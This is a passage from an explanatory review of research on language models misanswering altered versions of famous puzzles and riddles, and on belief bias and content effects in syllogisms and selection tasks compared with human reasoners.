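Other answers reused only part of the original solution. In one puzzle, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg have to cross a river with 20 kg of supplies. Their boat carries 100 kg, so they need nine crossings. In the easy version the boat carries 300 kg, so everyone can cross at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated the total weight as 290 kg and noted that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all go together and planned five crossings, fewer than in the original solution but with the same ferrying back and forth.

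The eight models whose solutions the annotators could read gave 477 wrong answers. Of these, 214 (45%) were near copies of the original, 178 (37%) contained some other trace of it, and 85 (18%) had no trace of it and may have been ordinary mistakes. Malek and colleagues left out o3 and R1 because those models often gave only a final answer.

Models also reached correct answers using reasoning from the original puzzle. In another puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The usual proof that they can never all become the same colour tracks remainders after division by three. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all 47 end up maroon. o1 still worked through the remainders, found that they did not rule out an all-maroon island,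 and answered "yes". This answer is correct, but the remainders alone do not prove that the chameleons can all become maroon. The annotators found traces of the original in 54 correct solutions, so accuracy alone understates how much the models relied on the familiar puzzles.

### The same logic in unfamiliar words

A model might fail an easy version because it can't do the reasoning, or because the edit left the wording unclear. To test whether resemblance to a famous puzzle caused the failures, Malek and colleagues had models rewrite 64 of the easy versions with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic and answer, then checked the rewrites themselves. In one rewrite, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. If each Spurs fan meets an Arsenal fan, everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

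| Model | Originals | Easy versions | Disguised easy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models did better on the disguised versions, and their average rose from 52% to 62%. This gain matters more than the drop from the originals, because an original and its easy version are different problems. The easy and disguised versions need the same reasoning, so the familiar wording is the most likely reason for the gain, although the rewriting may also have fixed some awkward phrasing.

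However, the models still got 38% of the disguised versions wrong, so disguising the puzzles removed only about a fifth of the failures. This is surprising because most wrong solutions contained traces of the original puzzles. Perhaps some models recognised the old puzzle despite its new wording, since football fans who switch teams in pairs are much like the chameleons in the original. Some of the "obvious" puzzles may also have been harder for the models than their designers expected.

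Changing the wording of ordinary exam questions has the opposite effect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that it lowered six models' accuracy by an average of seven points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The remembered answer to an ordinary question is correct, so a model does worse when new wording keeps it from recognising the question. Failing to recognise an altered puzzle helps because the remembered answer is wrong.

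### The Phantom Recall puzzles

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles by hand, changing numbers or conditions so that the answer changed. In one, a man must measure out four litres of water to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly four. The correct number of pourings is zero, and they marked "1" wrong. They reworded puzzles when a model found an unintended but valid answer, and turned 43 open-ended variants into questions with a limited choice of answers.

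Three people marked the answers of the six proprietary models, and an automated judge marked those of the five open models. The last column shows the effect of a stricter prompt. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give separate scores under that prompt only for the open models.

| Model | Variants correct | With stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | – |
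| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | – |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% | – |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but give no figures for individual models, so readers can't calculate each model's drop. They also write that models did significantly worse than humans on the variants, but they report no human scores.

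Some of the expected answers are debatable. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for years. He should choose the lions, because they will be dead. In the variant, the lions have gone only three days without food, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose them, on the grounds that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him. Lions can survive much longer than that, so this is a convincing example of a recall error. It resembles the Moses illusion, in which people miss a changed detail in a familiar story. But a careful reader could easily disagree with the official answer, which is the first room, apparently because the variant mentions a fireplace and the fire might stay inside it.

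In another variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the problem is to find the probability that any two collide. The intended answer is zero because the ants all go the same way. The models answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase this way, which is reasonable given the odd wording.

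It is also unclear how many of the wrong answers came from recalling the original puzzle. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues analysed 50 solutions from the open models and judged roughly half the steps sound and about 25% to 35% faulty. They classified the faults by whether a premise or an inference was wrong, which doesn't show whether a mistake came from recall. Malek and colleagues' count is better evidence on that point.

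### Prompts and step-by-step reasoning

The stricter prompt told models to read the problem twice, show every step and check the answer against the question. It also forbade memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. The open models gained between 5 and 10 percentage points, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reported an improvement of about 10% for proprietary models. With the prompt, the best open model still failed on more than 40% of the puzzles. The researchers had refined the prompt by testing it repeatedly and adding rules against the mistakes they saw, so it might help less on puzzles they had not tried.

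Models that reason at length before answering generally did better in both studies. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared o3, which reasons this way, with GPT-4o, which does not. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. But o3 is a different, newer model, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The same problem affects their comparisons of Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the gaps were much smaller.

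Malek and colleagues tested a closer pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version. The two did about equally well on the originals, but the Thinking version scored 17 points lower on the easy versions and 22 points lower on the disguised ones. Stronger recall of the famous puzzles probably doesn't explain the gap, since the gap was no smaller when the wording was unfamiliar. The Thinking version may have overcomplicated easy problems. Other models' wrong answers can also involve long reasoning. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' sample, Qwen's wrong solutions averaged 51 steps and one ran to 179, while Llama's averaged five.

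### Puzzles chosen because models failed on them

Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to check that large models still used the old solution or gave the old answer. If the models did neither, the writers had to edit the puzzle again. This is a good way to collect examples of recall errors, but it makes the errors look more common than they are.

Suppose a model handles 90% of such edits correctly. A writer who tries up to ten independent edits of each puzzle will find one that the model gets wrong for about 65% of the puzzles. If the collection contains only those edits, the model will fail on all of them if it repeats its answers, even though it fails on only one edit in ten. Mondorf and colleagues' search for the hardest arithmetic variants has a similar effect.

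The rule favoured edits that led models to give the old solution, so recall errors probably make up a larger share of the mistakes than they would in a random set of altered puzzles. It also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because a model that the writers used for checking is at a disadvantage against one released later. This could explain some of o3's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Malek and colleagues also filtered the disguised versions, keeping a rewrite only if the model that wrote it could solve it. They therefore compared puzzles chosen partly because models failed on them with rewrites chosen partly because a model succeeded. This may explain some of the ten-point gain, and a fairer test would keep every accurate rewrite whether or not a model could solve it. The individual solutions are still good evidence that these models sometimes answered a famous puzzle instead of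 the one they were given. How often they would do so on altered puzzles chosen without regard to the result is unknown.

### Easy questions for the models of late 2026

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. In 2026, Fascendini and colleagues still found a drop with thinking mode off, from 84.9% on genuine riddles to 50.7% on versions without the trick. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's First Exam* that the strongest current models make few mistakes on simple questions in general. This Google test from November has 544 questions that most people should find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

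The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer every version in a group correctly on every repeated try. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of that fall would happen even if the changes between versions had no effect. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. The stricter score therefore reflects both occasional lapses and any sensitivity to the changes. Kelly and colleagues also found that the five best models could solve every group when given four tries, which suggests that their failures come more from inconsistency than from a missing ability.

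These questions were also filtered, though less strictly. Five models, most of them less capable than the current best, tried the first question in each group four times each, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. A question that each model answers correctly 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of being included. The best models therefore score high even on questions selected for having caused a failure, and they would probably score higher on easy questions chosen at random.

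Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, so a model has no famous answer to recall. A high score therefore doesn't rule out recall errors on altered classics. Visual perception, which has little to do with logic puzzles, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

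## Models given the psychologists' own reasoning tasks

Testing models for belief bias requires content swaps rather than altered riddles. Later work on content effects in models usually starts from a study by Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. Their first version, in 2022, tested only models. In 2023 they also gave the same problems to people.

### Three tasks with new problems

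The psychologists' original problems are easy to find online, so Lampinen and colleagues wrote new ones. In the easiest task, the solver completes a sentence such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are..." by choosing "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". When the sentence begins "If seas are smaller than puddles", the logical answer is "bigger than seas", which is false in the real world.

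They wrote 12 sets of syllogisms for the second task. Each set used three terms, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, in all four kinds of argument from the 1983 experiments. The third was the selection task. One realistic rule was that children who are playing games must have finished their homework, and one arbitrary rule was that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Every task also had a version with invented words ("kleegs are smaller than feps").

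The main sample was 625 people in the UK, who each answered one question from each task. Another 360 people could earn a 50p bonus for solving the selection task. The five main models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2, all from 2022 or 2023. Lampinen and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to every permitted answer, rather than having the models write answers out. For the syllogisms and the selection task, they also adjusted for how probable the answer was without the question.

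### Belief bias in the syllogisms

People and models nearly always completed the sentences correctly, and content made no significant difference. The syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed.

The regression results in the preprint by Lampinen and colleagues imply the accuracies below for three of the models. The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a solver said "valid" for valid arguments than for invalid ones, and for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones. The first row gives the pooled figures for the 1983 students, who judged different arguments.

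| Solver | Correct when belief and logic agree | Correct when they conflict | Effect of validity | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1983 | 90% | 43% | 32 | 47 |
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 19 | 31 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 13 | 58 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 42 | 42 |

PaLM 2-M's answers depended far more on whether a conclusion was true than on whether it followed from the premises. Flan-PaLM 2's answers depended equally on both, which makes that model more logical than the students by this measure.

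When the four kinds of argument are equally common, the gap between the first two columns always equals the effect of belief. Such a gap is not evidence that a solver has become worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, as Rotello and Heit showed for people.

Lampinen and colleagues also report that people and three of the models were more sensitive to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, as in the 1983 study. But their test is weak evidence that belief changed this sensitivity. The interaction they tested amounts to whether a solver does better on valid arguments than on invalid ones, and a general tendency to answer "valid" would produce the same result.

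When Chinchilla had to pick the correct conclusion from all the possible ones, it did far better than chance and belief had less influence, which suggests that much of the models' bias lies in how they answer. In one experiment, human belief bias disappeared when people saw two syllogisms at once and had to choose the valid one.

### Differences on the selection task

People and models differed most on the selection task. Everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The regressions suggest that the faster 85% of people did worse than that, at about 8% for arbitrary rules and 12% for realistic ones. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, were right about 16% and 38% of the time, respectively. Realistic rules clearly helped only this slower group.

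All five models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them. The large models generally did better than people. People tended to mistakenly choose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models made this mistake less often than people did, but they were more likely to choose the card that made the "if" part false, which is also a mistake.

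These differences depend partly on the scoring method. Without the adjustment for how probable an answer was to begin with, PaLM 2-L got more than 75% right with every kind of rule, and some models' mistakes looked more like people's. Every model that scored above chance still did better with realistic rules.

Each realistic rule also came with a sentence about someone who had a reason to check it, such as a parent. The arbitrary rules had no such sentence, so the two kinds of rule differed in more than their content. The classic human experiments have the same problem.

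Two further sets of rules help separate the effect of familiarity from that of belief. One set combined parts of different realistic rules, for example that passengers leaving the US must have a medical degree. Models did well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did even better on them than on the realistic rules. The other set contradicted expectations, for example by requiring travellers abroad to show a driving licence and not a passport. Models fell to about chance on those, so contradicting expectations seems to have confused them more than strangeness alone. People did badly on both sets and showed no similar pattern.

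### Intuitive errors in earlier and later models

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested many more models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. They used 150 new versions of the three Cognitive Reflection Test problems and 50 questions with a false assumption, like the one about Moses. In one of the new versions, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 gave the tempting answer of $160.

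The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor tempting. The tempting errors became common only as models grew more capable, and then became rare:

| Model | Correct, out of all 200 | Tempting answers to the 50 false-assumption questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 10.5% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 79.5% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 8% |

GPT-3's errors did not come from missing facts, since it answered correctly every time Hagendorff and Fabi asked directly about the facts behind a false assumption. People who fall for the Moses question likewise know that the ark was Noah's. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, because GPT-3 solved every price problem once they removed the phrase "more than". Telling it to think step by step raised its score on the reflection problems only to 18%.

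Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that the later models did better because their developers had trained them to work in steps. They think it unlikely that the developers trained them on these problems, but could not check. The researchers' new versions also keep the structure of famous problems, so a model that had learned the usual explanation of the bat and the ball could apply it to a problem about kitchen appliances. The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about how models handle syllogisms, which can't all be solved with the same trick.

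Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, which is called instruction tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference between their two instruction-tuned models and the others, although this training might be expected to help a model follow an instruction to judge only the logic. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found that belief bias and two other human biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Flan-T5. One possible reason is that a model has to understand a task fairly well before it can make a systematic mistake on it, as the history of the tempting errors suggests. Another is that the people who write and rate the training examples prefer answers that sound true.

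### Rules about duties and rules about facts

Human participants did much better with deontic rules, such as the drinking law, than with descriptive ones. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of selection tasks that labels each rule as deontic or descriptive. Models also reasoned better with the deontic rules.

Abe and colleagues then tried to determine whether the models' mistakes came from confirmation bias or matching bias. A solver with confirmation bias looks for cases that support the rule, while one with matching bias picks the cards the rule names and ignores the word "not". For "if there is an A, there is a 2", both biases lead to choosing the A and the 2. For "if there is an A, there is not a 2", confirmation bias would lead to choosing the A and a number other than 2, while matching bias would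 still lead to choosing the A and the 2. The models' mistakes looked more like matching bias, which is also the better-supported explanation for people's mistakes.

Models resemble people more closely here than in the earlier study, where matching errors were less common in models than in people. The two studies used different models and problems, and the earlier study's error patterns depended on the scoring.

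The advantage of deontic rules may not extend beyond the selection task. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) had models judge simple arguments about duties and matching arguments about what is known or possible. For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia need not, then Mia is not a first-year student. The test included 1,120 single-premise arguments and 960 syllogisms. Some had content that fitted common sense, some had content that contradicted it, and some used invented words.

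Models showed content effects with both kinds of argument, but they were not consistently better at reasoning about duties. Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic points. For instance, they might accept that whatever is obligatory is permitted, but not the logically equivalent claim that whatever is forbidden is not obligatory. In the syllogisms, the presence of a "not" made more difference than whether the argument was valid.

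Deontic rules may help mainly by prompting a search for rule-breakers, which would explain the contrast between the two studies. The selection task requires such a search, while judging whether a conclusion follows does not. This explanation would also fit the human results, in which people did better at enforcing a rule than at finding out whether it was in force.

### The 2026 syllogism competition

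SemEval, a long-running series of competitions for language-processing systems, included a task on belief bias in 2026. Entrants had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of how believable they were. One training example, shortened here, had the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. Other parts of the competition added irrelevant premises and eleven languages besides English.

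The training set had 960 syllogisms, split almost evenly between the four kinds of argument. The organisers penalised systems whose accuracy varied between the kinds, using this formula:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with an accuracy of 95.3% and a content effect of 3.21 percentage points. Together, these gave it a score of 39 out of 100, and it placed 19th out of 35 in the main English contest.

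The penalty is so large that scores depend heavily on luck. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 of each kind. A single mistake would produce a content effect of about one point and cut a perfect score to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues simulated systems that were equally accurate on all four kinds of argument and so had no real bias. Only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than those systems would get by chance.

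The organisers' measure also covers more than belief. Half of it is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so a system that leans towards one answer regardless of content gets a high figure. An extreme case comes from Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*. One of their setups had a model translate each syllogism into logical notation and a program check the proof. Mistakes in translation usually made valid arguments look invalid:

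| Setup | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and proof checker | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 26.3 |
| Vote among five model setups | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 3.4 |

Each percentage is the share of correct answers. The first setup was barely affected by belief, yet it has a very large "content effect". The second setup combined open models from the Llama 4 and Qwen3 families with various prompts. Those models said "valid" less than one percentage point more often when the conclusion was believable, while the gap for the students in 1983 was 47 points. Akinfaderin and Diallo chose the five setups partly for their low content effects, so other models and prompts would probably show more bias. Even so, models available by early 2026 could judge most of these arguments on their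 logic.

The systems that did best often removed the content before judging the argument. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score in the main English contest by converting each argument to a standard form and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real nouns, and it reached 96.3%. These are good engineering solutions, but success with a lookup table doesn't show that the language model itself has stopped relying on belief.

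Kartáč and colleagues tested a small Qwen3 model, with four billion parameters, on syllogisms. Working alone, it judged 84% of their validation data correctly, with a content effect of 14.7. When the model only translated the sentences into formulas and a program checked the proof, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3. When the model was given the translated formulas and judged them itself, it did worse than with plain English, with 79% accuracy and a content effect of 20.2. The formulas still used English words as labels, so the subject of each argument was still recognizable.

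Of the 21 errors the full system still made on the validation data, ten came from wrong labels. For example, one syllogism reasoned that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so all birds are flightless. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the syllogism was labeled invalid. This wrong label agrees with common belief, so a system could be marked wrong for ignoring belief.

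### Results with step-by-step reasoning

Having a model write out its reasoning often reduces content effects but does not reliably remove them. Lampinen and colleagues found that a strong model with a large content effect on the selection task became fairly accurate on the arbitrary and nonsense rules when prompted to reason step by step. It improved most when the prompt included examples of exactly the reasoning required. Solved examples without the reasoning increased Chinchilla's content effect, because they helped it more on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

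Akinfaderin and Diallo found mixed results with newer models. Of the four kinds of prompt they tested, a short instruction to start by identifying the logical structure gave the lowest average content effect. But for Llama 4 Maverick, adding written reasoning to the worked examples raised the content effect from 3.8 to 10.1, even though one of the examples warned about believable conclusions. The rise may be partly chance, because these figures come from a sample of 200 syllogisms. By Kartáč and colleagues' formula, an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would show a content effect of nearly 6 on a sample that size.

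All of these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, and the competition included many small open models. The best 2026 models make few mistakes on simple questions, so their belief bias on ordinary syllogisms is probably small when they reason at length. Standard syllogisms may now be too easy to show whether the bias returns on longer arguments or when the models must answer immediately.

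### Similar averages and shared mistakes

People and models can both show a content effect and still find different problems hard, so Lampinen and colleagues compared their accuracy item by item, holding the type of content constant. If people solved one syllogism 10 percentage points more often than another, models solved it about 5 points more often. The figure for the sentence task was about 2.5 points. The selection task showed no significant relationship, perhaps because so few people solved it.

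So the problems that are hard for people and for models only partly overlap. Some of that overlap could come from logical form, since the 12 sets of syllogisms used several forms and some are harder for anyone. A stricter test would compare many arguments of identical form and equal believability, with enough people answering each one to measure its difficulty accurately.

Models were also less confident on problems that took people longer. Lampinen and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most likely answers, on a logarithmic scale. The link held for the sentences and syllogisms after the researchers controlled for content and for whether the answers were correct, but it did not appear in the selection task.

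Using new items does not rule out the possibility that models learned about the experiments in training. Textbook explanations of the selection task give the answer as the P card and the not-Q card, and a model that had learned this could apply it to rules about plural words and emotions. That would help to explain why large models beat people on arbitrary rules. Training text also contains many bad arguments for believable conclusions, along with descriptions of belief bias, and either could make a model as biased as people on another task.

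The link with response times is harder to explain in this way, because the problems were new and no textbook could have listed how long people took to solve them. But awkward wording, rather than difficult logic, could both slow people down and lower a model's confidence.

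## People and models tested on the same altered problems

Lampinen and colleagues changed what problems were about but kept their logic, and found similar biases in people and models. Comparisons that alter the problem itself give less consistent results. In one, models did much worse than people on riddles with the trick removed. In another, people and models made many of the same mistakes about everyday events. A third, which used a shuffled alphabet, led to a dispute about whether GPT-4 had failed to reason or only failed to count.

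### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a straightforward answer became correct. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but the girls have three umbrellas. In another riddle, the task is to name what has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and in the altered version it is to name what has keys and can open them (a locksmith, for instance).

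Each of the nine models answered every question ten times in separate sessions, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another model graded the 5,400 answers, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its grades. One hundred adults at Princeton University each wrote answers to three genuine and three altered riddles, with no time limit.

The table also shows how often each group gave an "inventive" answer, meaning one that relied on wordplay or some other trick.

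| | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Inventive answers, genuine | Inventive answers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |

Looking for a trick accounted for 91% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles, while taking the riddle literally accounted for 58% of people's mistakes on genuine ones. Shares of all answers are easier to compare, since people and models made different numbers of mistakes. On altered riddles, about 45% of the models' answers were wrong because they looked for a trick, while only 12% of people's answers were inventive, right or wrong.

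Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking for the rest, word for word. All nine models could finish the riddle about something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears (an echo). The second column below gives the share of riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Model | Riddles recited | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
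|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that could recite more riddles solved more of the genuine ones. The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If a model had a 50% chance of solving either version, recall one standard deviation closer to the original would raise its chance on the genuine riddle to 59% and lower its chance on the altered one to 43%. A general weakness at easy questions would not produce this pattern, but errors from recalling the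 original answer would.

A model can remember a riddle and still solve an altered version of it. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Opus 35%. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used thinking mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini did some hidden reasoning by default, that might explain the gap.

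### What the riddles can show about people

Most participants did not know the riddles, so the study did not really test them on altered versions of familiar problems. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the eight answers for which people already knew the riddle. For everyone else, the original was a hard problem and the altered version an easy one, so their better performance on the altered version is unsurprising. Someone who has never heard that the cowboy's horse is named after a weekday can't recall that answer by mistake. Only the excluded answers could have shown whether people make recall errors on these riddles, and eight answers are far too few to tell.

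People knew what riddles are like in general, but the format alone seldom led them to invent a trick. The models did so more often, although the study's design may exaggerate the difference, because each person saw both kinds of question and could notice that some were plain, whereas a model answered each question in a new session.

Nine of the 30 altered riddles still ask how something is possible. Someone who asks how it's possible to have 10 peaches, lose 3 and be left with 7 seems to want more than subtraction, and a cooperative listener may look for a catch. People mostly gave plain answers to the same questions, so the wording can't explain the whole gap between people and models, but it may affect models more.

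The main results use a lenient answer key, which accepts the horse's name as an explanation even when the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The key also labels the correct answers to five genuine riddles as literal, such as "a kitten" for what looks and acts like a cat but isn't one, so the division between literal and inventive mistakes is less exact than the percentages make it look. The overall pattern was the same under a stricter key, with people solving 36.7% of the genuine riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones.

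Finally, people could take their time, while the models gave quick answers and might have done much better with step-by-step reasoning.

### One-word changes to everyday scenes

Studdiford and Lupyan tested knowledge that both people and models have plenty of, such as what happens when someone turns on a stove. They wrote 433 short two-choice questions about a person called Ali and various objects. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. If the soup is on the table instead, the answer key lists "colder" as correct.

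Forty-six models and 142 people answered the questions, with each person answering 55. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The table shows their results for eight of the eleven categories.

| Example | People correct in this category |
|---|---|
| Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet? | 92% |
| Ali fills the sink. Is the empty glass on the table wet? | 79% |
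| Ali moves a bin with a box in it. Does the box move? | 88% |
| Ali moves a box that is in a bin. Does the bin move? | 70% |
| Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Where is Chicago? | 64% |
| A painting is north of Ali, who turns around. Where is the painting? | 58% |
| Ali is facing away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees. Where is Chicago? | 75% |
| A painting is to Ali's left, and Ali turns left. Where is the painting? | 67% |

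People did well when an action had its usual effect and worse when a small change removed that effect. They also did better with distant cities than with nearby objects, though turning around doesn't change what is north of a person in either case. The form of the question also mattered. If the soup got colder when Ali turned on the stove, people could easily work out that it must be on the table, but many failed to predict that soup on the table would get colder when he did so.

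Gemma 4 12B was the model that best matched people, and the same kinds of question were hard for both. Across the 22 combinations of category and question form, Studdiford and Lupyan found a correlation of 0.89 between people's accuracy and the strength of the model's preference for the right answer. The match was weaker on individual questions within a category, but in 15 of the 22 combinations the model predicted a person's answers about as well as the average participant's answers did.

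Online participants sometimes use chatbots, which could make people seem more like models than they are. Studdiford and Lupyan collected their main human data in January 2025, before AI agents were common, and found no separate cluster of participants whose answers looked like a model's.

Inattention doesn't explain all the mistakes. The researchers gave people in a second group another try at the questions they had got wrong and asked them to justify their answers. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and some defended them. The odds of a wrong answer the second time were about 3.8 times as high if the first answer had been wrong. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. It also states that only missed questions were repeated, so it is unclear how the calculation could compare them with questions people had first got right.

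### Stew, coffee and the answer key

Another set of questions changed only a noun that should not affect the answer. When there was coffee on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but when the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew would. Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such changes than people, and its results correlated moderately with theirs (0.40).

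Moving the soup from the stove to the table creates a changed-answer variant, and replacing coffee with stew is a content swap. People and models were sensitive to both kinds of change, so this is one of the few studies to connect them.

The stew result is hard to interpret because almost nobody gave the answer in the key. The question never says that the stew stays on the table. A reader might assume that Ali turns on the stove to heat the stew, because the question otherwise has little reason to mention the stove. People are less likely to heat a cup of coffee on a stove. If the reader does assume this, "warmer" is a sensible prediction, and people and models share a way of filling in an incomplete story.

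Some of the sample answers in the paper look wrong. In one question, a box is east of Ali, Ali turns around, and the listed answer is that the box is now west of Ali. In another, Mark is north of Milwaukee and goes west, and the listed answer is that he is now northeast of the city. These may be slips in the list of examples. But if the test's answer key had such errors, the test would count correct answers as mistakes and could make people and models appear to share failures that neither had.

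The strongest models resembled people least because they avoided many common human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with 61% for Gemma 4 12B. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people somewhat, in that it wrote more reasoning for questions they found harder, even after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the category and form of the question.

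### Switching off parts of the models

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the source of this resemblance. They studied attention heads, components that carry information between different parts of a text, and sorted them by the information that affected their output:

1. For each question, they wrote three versions in which the answer changed (the painting is south of Ali instead of north) and three in which only irrelevant content changed (a mountain replaces the painting).
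2. They ran the model on the original question, but replaced the activity of one head with its activity on one of the new versions.
3. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer.

The head was content-sensitive if the "mountain" version made the bigger difference, and abstraction-sensitive if the "south" version did, because it was then responding to the relation that determines the answer.

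Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off increasing numbers of content-sensitive heads, abstraction-sensitive heads and, for comparison, randomly chosen heads. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma 4 12B's answers less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads affected the resemblance less than switching off random ones. The same was true of the combined results from 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching is what makes the models' answers human-like.

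The experiment shows that the resemblance depends on heads that respond to content. This was partly inevitable, because people's accuracy varied with the content, and a model that can no longer tell stew from coffee can't vary in the same way.

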